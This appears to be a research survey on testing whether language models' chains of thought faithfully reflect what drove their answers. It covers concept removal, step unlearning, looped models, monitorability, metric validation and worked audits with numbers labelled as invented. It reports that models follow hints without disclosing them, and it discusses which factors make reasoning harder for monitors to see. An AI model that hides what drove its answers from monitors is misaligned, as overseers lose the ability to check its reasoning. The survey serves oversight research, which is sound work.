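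*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation behind a model's direct answer with that behind its answer after a chain of thought. The model answers the question immediately, then writes a chain. In another run, it reads the question and the chain and answers again. The researchers record the model's internal vector at a chosen layer, at the point where it gives each answer.

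The researchers compare the two vectors using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Training encourages each entry to stand for one recognizable thing, so they call the entries concepts. They use the same dictionary for both answers, so each entry means the same thing in both.

The shared concepts, S, are those active in both runs. The researchers subtract them from the vector r behind the direct answer:

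r′ = r − Σ aᵢdᵢ, summed over the concepts i in S.

Here aᵢ is how strongly concept i was active, and dᵢ is the direction that represents it. The model then finishes its computation from r′, and the researchers measure how much less likely it is to give its original answer:

Δp = P(answer | r) − P(answer | r′).

If the model gave B a probability of 0.80 before the removal and 0.30 after it, Δp is 0.50. A large drop means the direct answer depended on concepts that were also active after the chain. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as this reuse of causally important features across the two routes, which is narrower than reporting what produced the answer.

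The researchers tested five open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on word problems, logic questions and school science. Removing the shared concepts lowered the answer's probability far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts that were active in only one run. Removing the random concepts had almost no effect on the direct answer, even when the researchers made the two changes to the vector equally large. Removing the shared concepts from the run with the chain also had a large effect.

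Removing the concepts that were most strongly active in the direct run, whether shared or not, lowered the probability slightly more. So the shared concepts may matter partly because they are strongly active, although the size-matched control suggests that strength isn't the whole explanation.

### Resemblance is not use

A simpler approach would be to count how many concepts the two runs share, on the assumption that similar computations have similar causes. For the Qwen3 models, the dictionary keeps exactly 100 active concepts per run, and about half were shared, which gives an overlap of about 0.33 (50 shared concepts out of 150 different ones). Wang and colleagues calculated this overlap and two measures that also account for each concept's strength.

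All three measures predicted Δp poorly. Among cases with above-median similarity on the best measure, 54% also had an above-median drop in probability, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. The correlation was sometimes negative in early layers. Two runs can share many concepts that have little to do with the answer, such as the question's topic, or only a few that decide it. Similar internal activity is therefore weak evidence that a chain reflects what drove the answer.

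Even a large Δp doesn't show that those causes appear in the chain. In one logic question, Gemma-2-9B concluded from a passage about the decline of folk art in Beijing that folk culture needs protection. The researchers used automatically generated descriptions to interpret the shared concepts. Some matched the content of the chain, but others that influenced the answer did not appear in it.

A hint could produce the same result. Suppose the suggestion "I think the answer is B" sways the model toward B both when it answers the triangle question directly and when it writes a chain first. Concepts related to the suggestion could be active in both runs, and removing them would make B less likely. Δp would then be high even if the chain mentioned only the Pythagorean theorem.

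### How the effect varies with depth and model size

The effect of removing shared concepts depends on the layer. On the logic questions, it was largest at layer 24 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and at layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Wang and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly prepare the output. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the effect was largest at or near the first layers.

Results were fairly steady across layers in the Qwen3 models, but in Llama-3.1-8B, Δp differed by as much as 0.3 between neighboring layers. A researcher who tested only one layer of Llama could reach very different conclusions depending on the layer. The paper recommends reporting either the highest value or the average across layers. The average seems safer for comparing models, because the highest value may come from a single unusual layer.

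Larger models generally had larger effects. On the logic questions, removing the shared concepts from Qwen3-8B produced 96% of the drop caused by removing all active concepts, compared with 90% in Qwen3-1.7B. The weakest region was also earlier in the larger model, 23% of the way through compared with 44% in the smaller one. In the Gemma-2 family, the variation between layers fell from 23% of the average to 12% as the model grew from 2 to 9 billion parameters. These comparisons cover only two families, with two sizes in each.

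Despite the apparent conflict, the result may be compatible with the earlier finding that larger models relied less on their written steps. Δp measures whether the direct answer and the chain draw on the same concepts, not whether the model needs the chain. A larger model that can solve a problem with or without the chain could score higher on Δp and still depend less on the chain.

The researchers also tested only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a chain. This makes the two runs comparable, but it excludes problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps, such as the three-digit multiplications that GPT-4 otherwise failed. The chain is most likely to be part of the computation on those problems.

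The method takes only about 15 seconds per measurement on one graphics processor, but it requires access to the model's internal vectors and a dictionary trained on them. When the researchers changed the dictionary's size or sparsity, the results for individual questions stayed similar, with correlations above 0.8.

### Erasing a step from the model's weights

*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) presents FUR, a method that tries to erase the content of a reasoning step from the model's weights. Deleting a step such as "a pear is less dense than water" from the text of the chain doesn't remove the fact from the weights, so the model can still use it to answer.

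The model first answers the question and writes a chain of thought, which the researchers split into sentences. For each sentence, they train a fresh copy of the model for five rounds to make that sentence less likely. In each layer, they change only one set of weights, the set that earlier research had linked to stored facts. They also target only content words such as nouns, verbs and numbers, because targeting every word often left the model unable to write reasoning at all. They use sentences from other chains as examples of what the model should still be able to write.

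The researchers then ask the question again and have the altered copy answer immediately, without a chain. If erasing any one step changes the answer, they count the whole chain as faithful. They also measure how much each step contributed:

effect of step i = p(answer | original model) − p(answer | model with step i erased).

In this sense, a chain is "faithful" if it states knowledge the model relies on when it answers. The chain doesn't have to have caused the answer, because the model no longer has the chain when it answers again. A model that answered first and then accurately reported the facts it had used would pass.

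The table gives the share of chains that passed, followed by the share for which a planted mistake in the text changed the answer.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.6% / 16.2% | 44.3% / 18.0% | 29.3% / 29.9% | 30.7% / 32.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.4% / 31.1% | 68.6% / 45.9% | 64.9% / 65.5% | 71.0% / 48.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.0% / 31.6% | 60.0% / 35.7% | 45.3% / 36.8% | 48.2% / 30.2% |
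| Phi-3-mini | 39.1% / 27.6% | 46.2% / 38.5% | 54.0% / 52.2% | 22.2% / 49.7% |

Erasure changed the answer more often than planted mistakes did in 12 of the 16 comparisons, including all eight on the two sets of science questions. Tutek and colleagues conclude that text edits may underestimate faithfulness. The science questions mainly test stored knowledge, so they are the ones a model should be best able to answer from memory despite a mistake in the text.

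They treat their figures as lower bounds. An answer can survive because the erasure failed, because the model could reach it another way, or because the chain didn't contain what the model used. As with concept removal, the test covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain. It also suits facts better than arithmetic, which is harder to erase.

### When erasure damages something else

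The main weakness is that erasing one step may damage other knowledge. Training a model to forget that a pear is less dense than water could also affect what it knows about pears, water or density in general. If its answer then changes, the cause may be this wider damage rather than the loss of the stated fact.

Tutek and colleagues checked for damage in two ways. On 20 other questions from the same dataset, an average of 94.8% to 99.5% of answers stayed the same, depending on the model and dataset. Scores on the MMLU exam questions fell by at most 0.3 points. Broad damage seems to have been small, but the 20 questions may not include any about pears or density, where damage is most likely.

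Even slight damage can inflate the pass rate, because a chain passes if erasing *any* of its steps changes the answer. For Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA, erasing a step changed 4.3% of the answers to other questions, and the chains had about five steps each. If each erasure had an independent 4.3% chance of changing the answer by accident, 1 − 0.957⁵ ≈ 20% of chains would pass for that reason alone. The measured figure was 30.7%. On ARC-Challenge, the same calculation gives about 8%, far below the measured 39.6%, so that result is more convincing.

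Stronger erasure also correlated with more changed answers, at 0.935 on average. Tutek and colleagues read this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But they also note that stronger erasure damages the model, and a damaged model would change its answers more often. A useful control would be to erase an unrelated fact about the same subject, such as where pears grow, equally strongly.

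As further evidence, they report that GPT-4o-mini judged 67% to 94% of the chains that models wrote after the erasure to support a different answer from the original chain. However, the researchers had selected cases in which the model's answer had already changed both with and without a chain, so a high figure is unsurprising.

They also showed people a sample of 100 questions with their chains, and asked how well a highlighted step supported the answer. The ratings had only a 0.15 correlation with the measured effect of erasing the step. The correlation rose to 0.27 after they excluded steps whose erasure made the original answer more likely. An evaluator that judges steps by how important they look may therefore choose different ones from those that affected the model's answer.

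### Reasoning that stays in internal states

These tests compare a model's internal computation with its written chain of thought, so there is less text to compare when the model does more of its reasoning without writing. An ordinary transformer passes each new token through a fixed stack of layers once. It can carry out a longer calculation by writing intermediate results in its chain of thought and reading them back. *Looped* language models can instead pass the same internal states through the layers several times before writing anything.

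Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, built a family of such models called Ouro. If M is the whole stack of layers, an ordinary model computes M once, and a looped model with three passes computes

M(M(M(x))),

where x represents the input. Each pass starts from the states the previous one produced, so the model can build on intermediate results without putting them into words.

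A small component called a gate determines when the model stops. After pass t, it gives a probability λₜ of stopping there, assuming the model has not stopped earlier. The model stops once the cumulative probability reaches a chosen threshold. If λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.5, the cumulative probability is 0.2 after one pass and 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after two, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model stops after the second pass. Harder inputs can therefore get more computation without a longer chain.

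With four passes, Ouro models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. In controlled experiments, looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but looped models were much better at combining facts over several steps, the kind that a chain of thought would otherwise spell out. Zhu and colleagues also trained versions of Ouro to produce written reasoning.

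One claim about looped models is that their internal steps match the final output better than a chain of thought does, and that this indicates greater causal faithfulness. The steps do feed into the answer, since each pass works on the result of the last, but so do the layers in any transformer. A close match between an internal step and the output is not in itself evidence of what caused the output. The steps are also vectors, which an evaluator can't read as it would read a chain of thought, so their role in the computation doesn't make them an explanation.

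### What increases unwritten reasoning

Looping is one of several changes that can make written steps less necessary. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI researchers studied how a model's design and training affect monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect properties of the model's behavior, such as whether it will cause harm. They measured monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain contains.

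Models' ability to solve problems without a chain of thought improved with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity in the base model, the version before later training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5. Developers train base models to predict text, so ordinary progress in that training also tends to make written reasoning less necessary.

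draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and the later model's ability to work without a chain. A correlation alone wouldn't show that better prediction is the cause, because models with lower perplexity often differ in size, data and architecture too. For monitoring, though, the practical concern is the same if the two continue to improve together.

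Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. A model with that control could reason in writing and still keep something out of the text. However, the Russian business outlet Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitoring.

Pachocki and colleagues accept that both measures are imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's deployed model GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. According to draganover, Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which would be one possible reason.

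Developers have some choice over how easy a model is to monitor. Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a more powerful model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation to answer, which is a considerable expense for a company that handles millions of requests.

### Evaluators that read only text

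Short chains of thought give an evaluator less to check. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitorability improved as models wrote longer chains, and that monitoring a model's chain worked far better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. But length doesn't guarantee disclosure, since some long chains in Anthropic's tests left out the hint.

Running the reasoner and evaluator as separate calls still prevents the evaluator from using the reasoner's stored state, however much of the reasoning is unwritten, but it doesn't make the reasoner write down how it reached its conclusion.

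Suppose the reasoner writes only "The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm." It may have applied the Pythagorean theorem internally, remembered the 5-12-13 triangle, or worked backwards from a hint that the answer was B. The text is the same in each case, so even a better evaluator could not tell from it which happened.

The evaluator can reject the chain as incomplete, but if the reasoner then adds the missing calculation, it may be writing a justification for an answer it already has.

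## Combining the tests and deciding what they show

Different tests can give opposite results for the same chain of thought. Suppose a model takes B from a hint and then writes out the Pythagorean theorem without mentioning the hint. It fails the hint test, but if a researcher changes the hypotenuse in that chain to 15 cm and the model then answers 32 cm, it passes a test that edits the chain. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that there is no gold standard when nobody knows the model's actual reasoning. But researchers can judge a test by trying it on cases where they know the reasoning.

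### Cases where the faithful explanation is known

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates such cases by giving two copies of a model different false facts. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", the first copy is given the false fact that she is a researcher, and the second that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no, but for different reasons, so "She is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second.

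A test gets the pair right if it gives the faithful explanation a higher score. The share of pairs it gets right is its diagnosticity, a measure that *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced for other kinds of explanation:

D = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs).

The table shows the results for five tests of chains of thought, with Qwen2.5-7B before the slash and Gemma-2-9B after it. Random scores would give 0.50. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the prompt that influenced the answer with the parts that influenced the explanation.

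| Test | Fact checks | Analogies | Counting objects | Combining several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
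| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

No test beat chance on every task with both models. Paraphrasing was the most reliable. It beat chance significantly in five of its eight results, but was right only 56% to 61% of the time in those five. The filler test did well on fact checks with Qwen but usually favored the wrong explanation with Gemma, so a test that works on one model may mislead on another.

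Two further tests, including one that checks whether an explanation helps to predict the answer, scored between 0 and 0.077. Both tests give each explanation only a yes or a no, so the two explanations in a pair often tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The low scores therefore don't mean that the tests rated unfaithful explanations higher. For the tests that edit the chain, Zaman and Srivastava found that measuring the change in the answer's probability always worked better than recording only whether the answer changed.

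Their method has weaknesses too. In the main experiments, they put the false facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves, so the models were not explaining their own answers. They also checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to each model than the other explanation. For analogies, it was more predictable less than half the time, so it may not have matched the model's reasoning. CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 comes from the analogy task.

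### Comparing tests with human labels

Another approach is to compare the tests with people's judgments. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used about 1,300 chains that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. It scored each test by how often the test rated a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so random guessing would again score 0.50.

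Treating every wrong answer as unfaithful scored about 0.70, and no automatic test did better. A test that removes one step at a time scored only 0.349, because answers depended more on individual steps in chains that people had labeled unfaithful than in chains labeled faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover from losing a step. On wrong answers, no automatic test was detectably better than chance.

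A language model that read the question and the chain scored 0.782 overall, 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong answers. But people can't observe what produced an answer, so their labels may partly reflect how convincing the chain looks. A language model that reads the same text could agree with them for the same reason. The labels alone are less likely to explain the poor result for step removal, because it also did poorly when a hint had changed the answer.

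The researchers also warn against creating unfaithful examples by instructing a model to produce them. They trained classifiers on the internal vectors of models told to answer first and justify the answer afterwards, but these classifiers didn't recognize the chains of reasoning that people had labeled unfaithful. Some classifiers trained on cases where an undisclosed hint had changed the answer did recognize them.

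A test can also separate two models clearly but rank them in the wrong order. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), every proposed measure differed significantly between two models, but one measure of necessity ranked them in the opposite order from the evidence on how often they disclosed hints.

### Keeping only correct answers

In the chains labeled for *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), people marked 45% of those with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with right answers. Keeping only the chains with right answers would therefore lower the reported rate of unfaithfulness from 26% to 14%, even though *FaithCoT-Bench* describes the association between correctness and faithfulness as weak.

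Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured the same effect in a test that changes an intermediate value. They gave models arithmetic problems made of linked steps. In a separate run, they replaced one step with a new value, such as "S3 = 12 (given)", and used a program to calculate the resulting answer. They counted the model as faithful if it gave that answer. The table shows the results for GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems.

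| Answer to the original problem | Followed the change | Did not follow it | Share that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 299 | 216 | 58.1% |
| Wrong | 208 | 277 | 42.9% |
| All | 507 | 493 | 50.7% |

Keeping only the right answers raises the score from 50.7% to 58.1%, although the model's behavior is the same. If A is 1 when the model follows the change and C is 1 when its original answer is right, the gap is

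Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1) = (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) / 0.515 ≈ 0.074.

The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive when the model follows changes more often on the problems it gets right. If following changes is unrelated to getting the problem right, selecting right answers makes no difference.

All four models that made mistakes on the original problems had a positive gap, from 1.6 to 7.4 points, but the gap was statistically significant for only two of them. Some of the gap arises because right answers come disproportionately from easier problems. For GLM-5.3, differences in the number of steps accounted for 43% of the gap.

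The score also partly measures skill at arithmetic. A model that used the new value but then added wrongly would count as unfaithful, so better arithmetic raises both the score and the number of correct answers. The test also changed the problem rather than a chain of reasoning the model had written. These points limit what we can conclude about faithfulness from the score, but they don't affect the argument about selection.

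Pan and Pan recommend using all answers whenever possible, which suits a pipeline whose users don't know which answers are right. Other selection rules can also matter. Tutek and colleagues' erasure test uses only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain, while hint tests use only answers that the hint changed, so their percentages describe different sets of cases even for the same model.

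### Edits that alter the effect they measure

Editing a step can reveal how much the original step mattered only if the model treats the edited version in the same way. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, tested this assumption by having GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the chain contains

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.

They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the next result became 641. Across 256 such sums, the result changed to match the edit only 21.1% of the time, which suggests that the model rarely used the edited number.

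They then repeated the experiment but forced the model to use attention patterns recorded from unedited chains. The result followed the edit 73.3% of the time, compared with 14.7% when the patterns came from edited chains, so fixing the patterns doesn't by itself explain the increase. The edit apparently made the model rely less on the number it would normally have used.

An ordinary edit can therefore make a step look less important than it was. But 73.3% may not be the true figure, because forcing a model to use attention patterns from other sums is also artificial. The experiment covers one simple task that the model may be able to do without written steps.

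The number 511 appears twice in the chain, so changing only one copy makes the chain inconsistent. When Kang and colleagues changed both copies, the next result followed the edit every time. This suggests that researchers should change every copy of a value, though the model may then simply follow the text.

Edits can also make reasoning look more important than it was. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the last third of the reasoning chains for 300 math word problems. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 points when the chains ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia removed that line and kept the rest of the reasoning, accuracy fell by only 4 points. Most of the original drop came from the model copying the final line.

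In another experiment, the reasoning was right but the final line gave a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1% for Qwen2.5-32B. Garcia recommends checking where the chain states its answer, corrupting each part of the chain in turn, and testing whether the model can answer from the question alone. If it can, we learn little about the reasoning when corrupting the chain leaves the answer unchanged.

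### A worked audit

The following audit uses invented numbers. A researcher tests one model on 200 four-option questions and keeps all of them, including those the model answers incorrectly.

The researcher first cuts each saved chain in the middle and lets the model finish it without any edit. This resampling changes 12 answers, or 6%. The researcher then repeats the test with the same cuts but corrupts a step before each cut, changing every copy of the affected value. This changes 62 answers, or 31%.

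The changes on resampling are unsurprising. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that pairs of runs with identical prompts produced exactly the same text only 88.4% of the time, even with randomness set low.

The corrupted step changed 25 percentage points more answers than resampling did. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the standard error is

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 200) ≈ 0.037,

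and the 95% interval is 0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.037, or about 18 to 32 points.

However, both results come from the same questions, so a paired calculation is better. Its result depends on how many of the 12 answers that changed on resampling also changed after the corruption. The interval is about 19 to 31 points if all 12 did and about 17 to 33 if none did, so the conclusion is the same in either case.

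Next, the researcher adds a hint to each question. The hint moves 40 answers to the hinted option, and the reasoning credits the hint in 14 of those cases, or 35%. With only 40 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 50%. If the 12 random changes were spread evenly over the three other options, about 4 of the 40 moves would be due to chance, and the disclosure rate would be 14 / 36 ≈ 39%.

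The rate also depends on what counts as crediting the hint. In Young's data, the rates from a keyword search backed by a panel of language models differed from those of a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, by 2.6 to 30.6 percentage points, depending on the model being tested. A 30-point difference here would be 12 of the 40 cases, so the researcher should report a range.

The model's answers often depend on its written reasoning, but that reasoning often omits a cause. Corrupting one step changed about a quarter of the answers beyond the effect of resampling, yet in 26 of the 40 chains where the model followed the hint, it did not credit the hint. Both findings can hold because a hint can affect the answer by changing the reasoning. To check this, the researcher can give the model those 26 chains with the hint removed from the question and count how often it still gives the hinted answer.

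Averaging 25% and 35% into one faithfulness score would hide this pattern. The remaining 138 answers, which did not change after the corruption, also need checking, because the model may have ignored the corrupted step, openly corrected it, or shifted its attention to other parts of the text because of the edit.

### Auditing a split pipeline

For a split pipeline, the researcher can run the audit on the reasoner's proposed answer, the evaluator alone and the final output. In this example, both modules see the question and any hint. To test the evaluator alone, the researcher gives it chains that the reasoner wrote without the hint. For the corruption test, the researcher changes one step in each of those chains and leaves the later steps and the answer unchanged.

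The comparison should also include a single model that writes a chain, reviews it in the same context and then answers. This model should get as much compute as the two modules combined, counting both input and output tokens. Otherwise, the two modules could do better because of the extra compute rather than the split. The numbers below are again invented.

| Result on 200 questions | Reasoner's proposal | Evaluator alone | Pipeline's final answer | Single model, equal compute |
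|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes on resampling | 12 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Answer changes after a corrupted step | 62 | 8 | 26 | 30 |
| Answer moves to the hinted option | 40 | 15 | 24 | 26 |
| Text credits the hint in those cases | 14 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Hidden influence | 13% | 6% | 9% | 9% |

Hidden influence, the share of all answers that follow the hint without disclosing it, is 13% for the reasoner's proposals and 9% for both the pipeline and the single model. Because the single model does as well as the pipeline, the drop from 13% to 9% isn't evidence that a separate evaluator helps. With 200 questions, the 95% interval for the difference between the pipeline and the single model runs from about −6 to 6 points, so the audit doesn't show that they are equally good either.

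The corrupted steps changed 62 proposals but only 26 final answers. If those 26 were all among the 62, the evaluator restored the original answer in the other 36 cases. If it pointed out the corrupted step in only 20 of those 36, the remaining 16 were probably bypasses.

The evaluator's answer changed in only 8 cases when it read a chain with a corrupted step, but this doesn't show that it noticed the errors. If it identified the corrupted step in 90 of the 200 chains, it overlooked or excused the error in the other 110. The researcher should also measure how often it flags sound steps as errors.

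A further run could withhold the hint from the evaluator. If the number of final answers that moved to the hinted option then fell from 24 to 12, that would be evidence that the split itself helps, because a single model that writes and reviews its chain in one context still has the hint when it reviews. The researcher should also compare accuracy, because a pipeline could be less affected by hints only because it withholds information that it needs to answer correctly.

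### Matching claims to tests

Several scores from the same test are not independent evidence. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), three ways of scoring the same edits correlated at 0.67 or higher, so the choice of score mattered little, but any fault in the edits would affect all three. Agreement between tests that could fail for different reasons is stronger evidence, if they test the same claim.

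| Claim | Tests that bear on it | Why a good result may mislead | Why a bad result may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steps are sound | Checking each step; planting errors at known places; including flawed chains with right answers | The evaluator may judge by the answer or fill in missing steps | The evaluator may object to sound steps |
| The answer depends on the steps | Corrupting a step and comparing with resampling; truncating or replacing the chain; removing a hint but keeping the chain written under its influence | The model may obey the edited text or copy a stated answer | The model may repair the edit or stop using the edited step |
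| No important cause is omitted | Adding hints; changing one fact in the question at a time; predicting answers to changed questions; tracing the internal computation | The cause that mattered may not be among those tested | The criterion for disclosure may be too strict, or the answer may have changed by chance |
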